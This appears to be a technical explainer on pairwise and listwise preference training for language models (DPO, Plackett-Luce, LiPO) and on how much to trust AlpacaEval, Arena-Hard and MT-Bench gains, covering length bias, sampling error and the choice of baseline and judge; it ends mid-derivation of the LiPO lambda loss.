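# Pairwise and listwise preference optimisation for language models, and how far their benchmark gains can be trusted

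## How models are trained on preferred answers, from one pair to a ranked list

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better, whereas earlier training stages give it text to imitate. A person or another model compares two or more responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones. Pairwise methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, use two responses at a time, while listwise methods use a ranking of several.

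Researchers who favour training on lists argue that a ranking of four responses carries more information than a comparison of two of them, and that reducing the ranking to one pair discards the rest. They usually support this argument with higher scores on benchmarks where a language model acts as judge. But those scores can also rise because the training data contains more responses, the settings are better chosen, or the judge favours long answers.

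### From examples to preferences

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If the text is "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step after pretraining. In SFT, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses until it answers in the form that users expect.

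Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is appealing partly because people often find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. People are also better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

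Developers collect the data by sampling several responses to each prompt, often from the SFT model itself, and having someone label them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even careful human labels are quite noisy.

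Today a strong language model does much of the labelling. In UltraFeedback, a prominent dataset used in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), there are about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored every response from 0 to 10. Other datasets are built directly as pairs. According to Lambert, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

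The older way to use such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, to give preferred responses higher numbers. They then train the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. Without that penalty, the policy can start to produce text unlike the reward model's training data, and the scores for such text are unreliable.

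### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective. For a prompt x, find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y, the average is over responses sampled from π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. Beta (β) sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

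Both terms average over the same responses, so they merge into a single average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

The reward term equals log exp(r(x, y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm, which becomes the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is almost a policy in its own right. It gives each response a weight, and the only trouble is that the weights do not add up to one. Their sum over all possible responses is the normalising constant

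Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. When β is 0.1, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response 2.7 times more likely relative to another than it was under the reference model. When β is 0.5, their value for summarisation, the same advantage makes it only 1.2 times more likely.

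As a recipe, though, the formula is of little use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to obtain Z(x). The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It needs nothing beyond the probabilities that the two models assign to y. The second term still contains Z(x), and to remove it the derivation needs an assumption about how preferences arise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

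P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability for each human verdict in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Training makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible. If s stands for the implicit reward under the current policy, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

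−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l))

In theory, dropping the per-prompt constant does not matter. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant predict the same preferences and have the same best policy.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with weight β σ(s(y_l) − s(y_w)). A badly misordered pair gets a weight close to β, and a pair that the policy already separates by a wide margin gets almost none. In the original experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

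The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, which also widens if both responses become less probable and the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as a frequent outcome. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data. It remains unclear how much harm this does in practice.

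Preference training such as DPO makes small adjustments to a model that can already answer. *Instella* (2025) describes an open model with 3 billion parameters, trained with SFT for three passes over 2.3 million instruction-response pairs and then with DPO on 0.76 billion tokens of preference data. The peak learning rate for DPO was one-twentieth of that for SFT.

### From two responses to a ranking

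The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the whole list, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and go on until none remain. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) calls it a common model for comparisons among K responses, K being the list size. For three responses ranked y₁, y₂, y₃, the probability is

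[exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))] × [exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))]

A ranking of K responses amounts to K − 1 choices, because the last choice has only one option.

The step that produced DPO works here as well. Replace each reward by its expression in terms of the policy, and the unknown β log Z(x) adds the same amount to every reward on the list. This multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, and so, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, put it, the constant cancels at every stage. The resulting loss, PL-DPO, adds up one term for each position k in the ranking:

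log(exp(s_k) + exp(s_k+1) + … + exp(s_K)) − s_k

where s_k is the implicit reward of the response in position k. With two responses only one choice remains, with probability exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). That equals σ(s₁ − s₂), and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore PL-DPO with a list size of two, and the two methods can only come apart from the third response onwards.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the Plackett-Luce version of DPO in an appendix to the original paper but reported no experiments with it. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still calls it "far less used in practice" than the pairwise form. Yet listwise training is older than DPO. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses, because once a labeller has read the prompt, judging four responses takes little more effort than judging two. They trained their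 reward model on the probability of that pick, which is the first choice in the Plackett-Luce model without the later ones.

### Four ways to use the same ranking

A developer who has a ranking of K responses need not train on all of it. They can keep only the best and worst responses, which uses the least data. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that many academic studies do this after scoring several responses with a reward model. The developers of Zephyr, an early open model trained with DPO, instead paired the best of four UltraFeedback responses with a random one of the other three.

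A ranking of K responses can also be turned into K − 1 pairs by matching the best response with each of the others, or into K(K − 1)/2 pairs by using every pair the ranking implies. With every pair included, four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on all pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also used all pairs in one of the first tests of DPO, sampling four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and building six pairs from each set. The remaining option is to train on the whole ranking at once, with the Plackett-Luce loss.

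A ranking and the full set of pairs drawn from it contain the same order, but they can train a model differently. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, says that breaking a ranking into pairs keeps the data but loses its joint structure. If a labeller puts y₁ above y₂ and y₂ above y₃, then y₁ must be above y₃, yet the summed pairwise loss counts this as a third piece of evidence. The InstructGPT team ran into a practical form of this problem. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each response appeared in several strongly correlated comparisons. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch and dividing the loss by the number of pairs.

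If the true order is y₁, y₂, y₃ and the policy's current implicit rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, the policy wrongly favours y₂ over y₁. The pairwise losses are 0.85 for y₁ over y₂, 0.55 for y₁ over y₃ and 0.44 for y₂ over y₃, or 1.85 in total. Under Plackett-Luce, the same rewards give y₁ a 32% chance of being the first choice, a loss of 1.13, and then give y₂ a 65% chance against y₃, a loss of 0.44, for a total of 1.57. Both totals include the same loss for y₂ over y₃, so they differ only because the pairwise loss compares y₁ with each of the other responses separately, while Plackett-Luce compares it with both at once.

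For each way of using the ranking, the table gives the loss and its push on each response, which is how fast the loss falls as that response's implicit reward rises.

| Use of the ranking | Loss | Push on y₁ | Push on y₂ | Push on y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst only | 0.55 | +0.43 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Best against each other one | 1.41 | +1.00 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| All pairs | 1.85 | +1.00 | −0.22 | −0.78 |
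| Whole ranking (Plackett-Luce) | 1.57 | +0.68 | −0.08 | −0.59 |

Every version pushes y₁ up and y₃ down, but they differ in how they treat y₂, the response that the policy overrates. Training on only the best and worst responses gives y₂ no direct correction. Comparing the best response with each of the others pushes y₂ down hardest. With all pairs or the whole ranking, the comparison with y₁ pushes y₂ down, but the comparison with y₃ offsets most or some of that push. The largest downward push therefore falls on y₃, which the policy already ranks last. The table shows the push on each response separately. Because all responses share the network's weights, an actual training step can move them differently.

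The two losses are on different scales, so the smaller Plackett-Luce total does not mean a better fit. On this prompt, the all-pairs loss gives y₁ a gradient about 1.5 times as large as Plackett-Luce does, which under plain gradient descent resembles a higher learning rate. If a researcher tunes the settings for one loss and reuses them for the other, any difference in results may come from the settings rather than the losses.

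### Why pairs and lists are hard to compare fairly

The most natural experiment compares DPO on one pair per prompt with a listwise loss on four responses. This changes the objective and also doubles the number of responses the model is trained on. Wu and colleagues correctly write that for three or more responses the Plackett-Luce loss is strictly more informative than any single comparison drawn from the same list, but a single comparison is a weak baseline. All the pairs from the list together contain the full order, and processing them need not take more compute than the listwise loss, because a program can compute each response's probability once and reuse it in every pair.

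Chen and colleagues ran some of the missing comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, using DPO with three ways of choosing pairs, and compared the results with those from their own listwise loss, InfoNCA. They tested the models on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, and on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's. They also asked people to choose between each model's answers and those of the model trained with DPO on one pair per prompt.

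| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human preference over one-pair DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against one random other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each other one | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four responses with their scores | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

The first three rows share an objective and differ only in which pairs they use, but the human preference rate varies by ten points among them, and the version that people liked best has the lowest MT-bench grade. Chen and colleagues call using all six pairs harmful compared with simple pruning. That seems too strong, since it lost 0.3 points on AlpacaEval and gained slightly on MT-bench. InfoNCA leads on both automatic benchmarks, but its training targets come from GPT-4's numerical scores, which DPO doesn't use and which distinguish a narrow win from a large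 one. Its lead could be due to these scores as easily as to training on a list.

A further test by the same team better isolates the effect of the data. They held the loss fixed, always kept the best response, and raised the number of responses per prompt from two to four. InfoNCA's MT-bench grade rose from 7.38 to 7.63 and its AlpacaEval score from 90.7 to 92.4, though the AlpacaEval score dipped to 90.2 with three responses. More responses per prompt therefore seem to help a little.

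*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a firmer version of the same result. PL-DPO and the paper's own method, which weights each pair by its effect on a ranking metric, both improved with lists longer than two, and so did ordinary pairwise DPO when it trained on pairs from those lists. In the UltraFeedback experiment, however, training on all six pairs did poorly. The data may explain the difference, though neither experiment tests this. Liu and colleagues sampled their responses from the SFT model and had a reward model compare them, whereas the UltraFeedback responses come from a variety of other models.

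A training set with one pair per prompt can still draw on a longer list of responses. If a developer samples five responses and keeps the best and worst, the preferred response is the best of five, which tends to be better than the winner of a random pair. A pairwise baseline trained on such pairs already benefits from the extra sampling and most of the labelling. A comparison of objectives therefore has to use the same prompts, responses and labels for both losses, and tune the learning rate and β separately for each. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, so even a small uncontrolled difference in the data is a serious alternative explanation for any gain attributed to a new loss.

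With a fixed number of responses, longer lists cover fewer prompts. For example, 40,000 responses cover 20,000 prompts in pairs but only 10,000 in lists of four. Lists save human labellers reading time, which is why Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers at once. Most of that advantage disappears when a reward model scores each response separately.

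## AlpacaEval: how a judge's choices become a score

Comparisons of pairwise and listwise training often rest on small gains in AlpacaEval scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, switching from one pair of responses per prompt to scored lists of four raised the score by less than two points. Whether such a gain is meaningful depends on how the score is calculated and how much it would change with different prompts, another baseline or another judge.

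### From 805 prompts to a win rate

AlpacaEval's prompts come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which combined five public test sets: 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The combined set stands in for the instructions people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford, because privacy rules prevented publication of the demo's data. The prompts are fairly simple requests in English, such as for the causes of the Great Depression or a rap version of a Martin Luther King speech, and AlpacaEval's documentation warns that they may not represent advanced uses of language models.

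The tested model answers all 805 prompts. The benchmark's developers generated and stored the baseline's answers in advance. In the first version of AlpacaEval, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2, which replaced that version in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) as both baseline and judge.

For each prompt, the judge receives the instruction and both answers, with the answers in random order because judges tend to prefer the first one. AlpacaEval labels the answers m and M and asks the judge for a single token, the label of the better answer. The software records the probability that the judge assigned to the label of the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for three prompts, the win rate is 53%, although the tested model wins only one of the three. A separate "discrete"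 win rate counts each prompt as won or lost, which here gives 33%. A full run takes a few minutes and costs less than $10.

To check the judges, AlpacaEval's developers asked four people to compare the same two answers on each of about 650 prompts. The first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time. A single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, so by this measure the judge did better than a human labeller. But a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, only seven points less than the judge.

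### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts than AlpacaEval. The first version has 500, selected from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The judge first writes its own answer, then gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. Version 2.0 has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative writing tasks. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and its judge usually grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline answer.

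The table gives the original settings, as Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 750 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | none for grades | GPT-4 |

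AlpacaEval 2 is still in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses its official judge prompt and reports the raw and length-controlled win rates, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both of these and the discrete win rate. Both versions of Arena-Hard are also still in use, so a paper has to state which one it used. Lushtaku and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on both versions with the same judge, and it won 81% of its comparisons on version 0.1 and 50% on version 2.0.

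The choice of judge varies more. Lushtaku and colleagues ran all these benchmarks with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weights model, as the judge. Open weights make the scores easier to reproduce, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model and leave nobody able to reproduce the old scores. But the new scores don't match the published leaderboards, as the team warns.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

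Judges favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer, so a model's raw win rate can rise without any improvement in quality. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly. They estimate it with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt x:

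P(m beats b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x)

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation across prompts. φ measures how strongly longer answers are associated with winning for this model, and tanh makes the effect level off when the difference is large. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. The baseline might be far ahead on coding tasks, for example, and only slightly ahead on others.

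The developers first estimated γ_x for each prompt using all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model to that model's own 805 preferences, so adding a new model leaves earlier scores unchanged. A weak penalty on φ makes it harder to exploit the correction by truncating bad answers.

To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the software sets d to zero, which removes the second term, and averages what is left:

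length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x)

Suppose that the strength term is −0.2, φ is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. The regression then predicts that the tested model has a 45% chance of winning when its answer is as long as the baseline's, 56% when it is one standard deviation longer, and 59% when it is two standard deviations longer. A model that usually writes long answers could therefore win more than half of its comparisons and still have a length-controlled rate of 45%.

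Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO and scored on the best of 16 sampled answers had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4, but its answers were almost twice as long as GPT-4's. After length control, GPT-4 led by 38.1% to 30.0%.

Dubois and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control greatly narrowed the range, but changing the instruction still moved the score by about ten points, which is more than most gains that papers attribute to a new loss.

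Some of that swing may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful content, so if a model's longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, the length adjustment removes that advantage too, and the length-controlled rate understates the model's quality.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can estimate how length affects a model's win rate only if the model produces both long and short responses, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, its equal-length win rate is an extrapolation. The paper suggests that this problem may have inflated one of its own results, the length-controlled win rate of an SFT model, which looked too high next to the model's score on another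 benchmark.

### How well the scores match human votes

The main evidence for length control is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues ranked 38 models by their AlpacaEval scores and by the Arena's human votes, then computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is uncertain with so few models, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

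The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because raw win rates on the leaderboard ran from about 2% to 50%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the Arena-Hard paper, reports that MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but scored only 22.6% on a stricter measure, which gives credit for a pair of models only if the benchmark separates them with 95% confidence and in the Arena's order. On the same kind of measure, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports 64.4% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 75.5% for Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard paper had reported 90.8% for its own benchmark, most likely because the two papers compared different models.

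Newer models are closer in quality, and judges' rankings of them agree less with human votes. Lushtaku and colleagues had several judges compare the answers that 20 models gave to 100 English prompts. The models all had many votes in a recent release of Arena data. With AlpacaEval's judge prompt and GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, the rank correlation with the human votes was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.91. No other judge in the test exceeded 0.78. These scores had no length control, so they don't refute the figure of 0.98, but the evidence for that figure still seems to come mainly from the 2024 test.

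The same judge agreed with individual votes only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers reached only about 0.2 when they relabelled 200 prompts themselves, which means much of the disagreement is between people.

Human votes also have a style bias. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, introduced ratings that control for answer length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. A benchmark that agrees perfectly with uncorrected votes would reproduce whatever preference voters have for long, heavily formatted answers.

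The most relevant evidence for comparisons of training methods comes from the AlpacaFarm experiments. Dubois and colleagues used several methods to train models from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, once with simulated preferences and simulated judges, and once with human preferences and human judges. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.94. This result is encouraging, but the simulated judge was a pool of 13 differently prompted annotators, while AlpacaEval 2 uses a single judge. Some of the methods also barely improved on SFT, so they were easier to tell apart from the better ones than two well-tuned versions of DPO would be from each other.

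### Sampling error, and why shared prompts call for a paired comparison

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are a sample of the requests people might make, and a different sample would give a different win rate. If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 805 prompts, 2.2 with 500 and 5.6 with 80. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is 3.5 points on AlpacaEval and 11 points for a win rate on MT-Bench's 80 questions. Fractional preferences vary slightly less than wins and losses, so their standard error is slightly lower.

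The error in the difference between two methods' scores would be 2.5 points if each method answered its own random set of 805 prompts. In practice both methods answer the same prompts, and some prompts are easy or hard for both. Only prompts on which the two methods receive different verdicts affect the difference.

Suppose that method A beats the baseline on 420 prompts and method B on 395, a gap of 3.1 points. If A alone wins on 65 prompts and B alone on 40, the two differ on 105 prompts and the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. The gap is then 2.4 times its standard error, which most researchers would call significant. If A alone wins on 165 and B alone on 140, the win rates are the same, but the standard error is 2.2 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell which case applies from two win rates with separate standard errors. They need the verdicts for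 each prompt, or a standard error for the difference itself.

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* reports an interval of this kind, though for three other benchmarks. It pools their prompts, resamples them 10,000 times and recomputes the difference between two methods each time. AlpacaEval's documentation also uses paired tests. On the first version, 150 prompts were enough to distinguish 74 of 78 pairs of models, but those models' win rates ranged from roughly 15% to 95%.

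Detecting smaller gaps takes far more prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated that if one model wins 55% of the prompts on which the two models get different verdicts, it takes 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is better. Even with the most informative baseline tested, 39% of prompts gave both models the same verdict, so the benchmark would need about 1,000 prompts in total. Neither AlpacaEval nor Arena-Hard is that large.

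They recommend a simpler design for papers that propose a new training method, in which the judge compares the new model's answers directly with those of the existing method. Every prompt then provides evidence about which method is better. But none of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. A researcher who trains each model once cannot tell how much of the gap would remain with a different random seed.

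### What the small standard error leaves out

Papers that use AlpacaEval 2 report standard errors near 1.7 points for the raw win rate and near 0.3 for the length-controlled one. The smaller figure probably measures something much narrower than the uncertainty of the score, so a one-point gain may be less reliable than that figure suggests.

AlpacaEval's documentation defines the raw figure as the standard error of the preferences, averaged over the instructions, but doesn't define the length-controlled one. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes both as standard errors of the mean, which suggests that the software applies the same formula to the regression's 805 predictions at equal length. The sizes fit this reading. With 805 prompts, a standard error of 1.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 48 points, close to the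 maximum of 50 for all-or-nothing verdicts. A standard error of 0.3 implies one of about 9 points, which is plausible for smooth predictions but far too small for actual verdicts.

If this is right, the small standard error captures only part of the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. At equal length, the predictions vary between prompts only because the prompts differ in difficulty, so the standard error reflects the mix of easy and hard prompts. It leaves out the scatter of the real verdicts around the predictions, and therefore the uncertainty in the coefficients, which the software estimates from those verdicts. If the regression had no length or difficulty terms, every prediction would equal the raw win rate and the standard error would be zero, but a new set of 805 prompts would still typically move the win rate by almost two points.

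A proper way to estimate the standard error of the length-controlled rate is to resample the prompts, refit the regression each time and measure how much the rate varies. The result could exceed the raw rate's standard error. In an ordinary linear regression, predicting at zero length difference multiplies the error by the square root of 1 + (a/v)², where a is the average of the length variable and v its standard deviation. When a equals v, the error grows by about 40%. This is only a rough guide, because AlpacaEval's regression is logistic and has a penalty on φ, but a is large relative to v for models with consistently long answers, and the length correction matters most for those models. Without a resampled estimate, it is safer to use the raw standard error for both rates.

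### Why the baseline and the judge have to match

GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval and 23.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Alpaca 7B's win rate fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. The models were the same, but AlpacaEval 2 had a stronger baseline and a different judge. The scores near 90% in Chen and colleagues' experiment probably come from the first version, and if so, they can't be compared directly with the scores of 20% or 40% in later papers.

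Some papers use the SFT model from which training started as a baseline. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* measures win rates against either that model or GPT-4. A comparison with the SFT model directly shows what preference training added, but it gives very different win rates from a comparison with a stronger model. Suppose an SFT model beats GPT-4 Turbo 5% of the time, and after preference training the new model beats the SFT model 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new model should beat GPT-4 Turbo about 11% of the time. The same improvement puts the win rate 20 points above parity against the SFT model, but raises it by only about six points against GPT-4 Turbo. A pretrained base model is an even easier opponent than the SFT model, since it often fails to answer the question at all.

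Even this conversion is unreliable, because judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) checked AlpacaEval's prompts for inconsistent preferences among three models, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these occurred on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they occurred on more than 20%. Averaging over all prompts removed the outright cycles between models, but the ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. When every model was compared with every other, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

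Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the baseline more systematically, using 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard 2.0. Depending on the judge, the rank correlation with human votes differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between the best and worst baselines, about as much as it did when the judge was changed. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, they checked each baseline's ranking against one built from all 55 pairings. Using Mixtral 8x22B as the baseline put only one pair in the wrong order, compared with six for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and 11 for the weak Falcon 40B.

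The judge changes the distances between models even when it leaves their order alone. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare four models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Each row gives the four models' win rates under one judge:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Mistral Large (%) | GPT-4, June 2023 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
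| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gaps depends on the judge. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, by 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus is, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large is. Part of this variation comes from judges preferring their own answers, which raises Mistral Large's score most when it is the judge. A two-point gain in one paper and a fifteen-point gain in another could therefore reflect the same difference between two models if the papers used different judges.

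## LiPO: seven ranking losses trained on the same lists

Search engine developers have long worked on loss functions that train a model to rank documents for a query. Liu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind applied such losses to language models in *LiPO*, posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained the same model with seven losses, each on the same lists of eight responses, so the pairwise losses had as much data as the listwise ones. The models are now several generations old, so the win rates are mainly useful for comparing the losses.

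### From search results to responses

In learning to rank, the training data consists of queries, a list of documents for each query, and a label for how relevant each document is. A model scores the documents, and a search engine sorts them by score. Liu and colleagues replace the query with the prompt, the documents with responses, and the score with the implicit reward. Any ranking loss can then train a language model. For example, RankNet, an early method, sums log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) over all pairs in which item i has the higher label. With implicit rewards as the scores, this is DPO on all pairs.

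Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains why RankNet's loss is poorly suited to search. The loss approximates the number of misordered pairs, regardless of where they occur in the list. In one example, moving the top result down three places and the lowest relevant result up five reduces the number of misordered pairs from 13 to 11. This improves the loss but makes the ranking worse for users who only look at the first few results.

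Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) measures ranking quality, with more weight on the top of the list. Each item has a gain, G = 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is its label, and a discount, D = log₂(1 + rank), where rank is its position when the list is sorted by the model's current scores. DCG is the sum of G/D over the list.

In the earlier example with three responses, the true order was y₁, y₂, y₃, but the policy's implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 put y₂ first. If the labels are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the gains are 0.866, 0.516 and 0.072. The discounts are 1 for first place, 1.585 for second and 2 for third. The policy's order has a DCG of 1.10, compared with 1.23 for the correct order.

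Gradient descent can't optimise DCG directly. The measure changes only when two items swap places, so a small change in the scores usually has no effect on it and the gradient is zero. LambdaRank, the successor to RankNet, avoids this by multiplying the RankNet loss for each pair by how much the ranking measure would change if the two items swapped places.

### How the lambda loss weights each pair

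Liu and colleagues use the same idea in their preferred method, LiPO-lambda. Its loss for one prompt is a sum over all pairs in which response i has the higher label:

lambda loss = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

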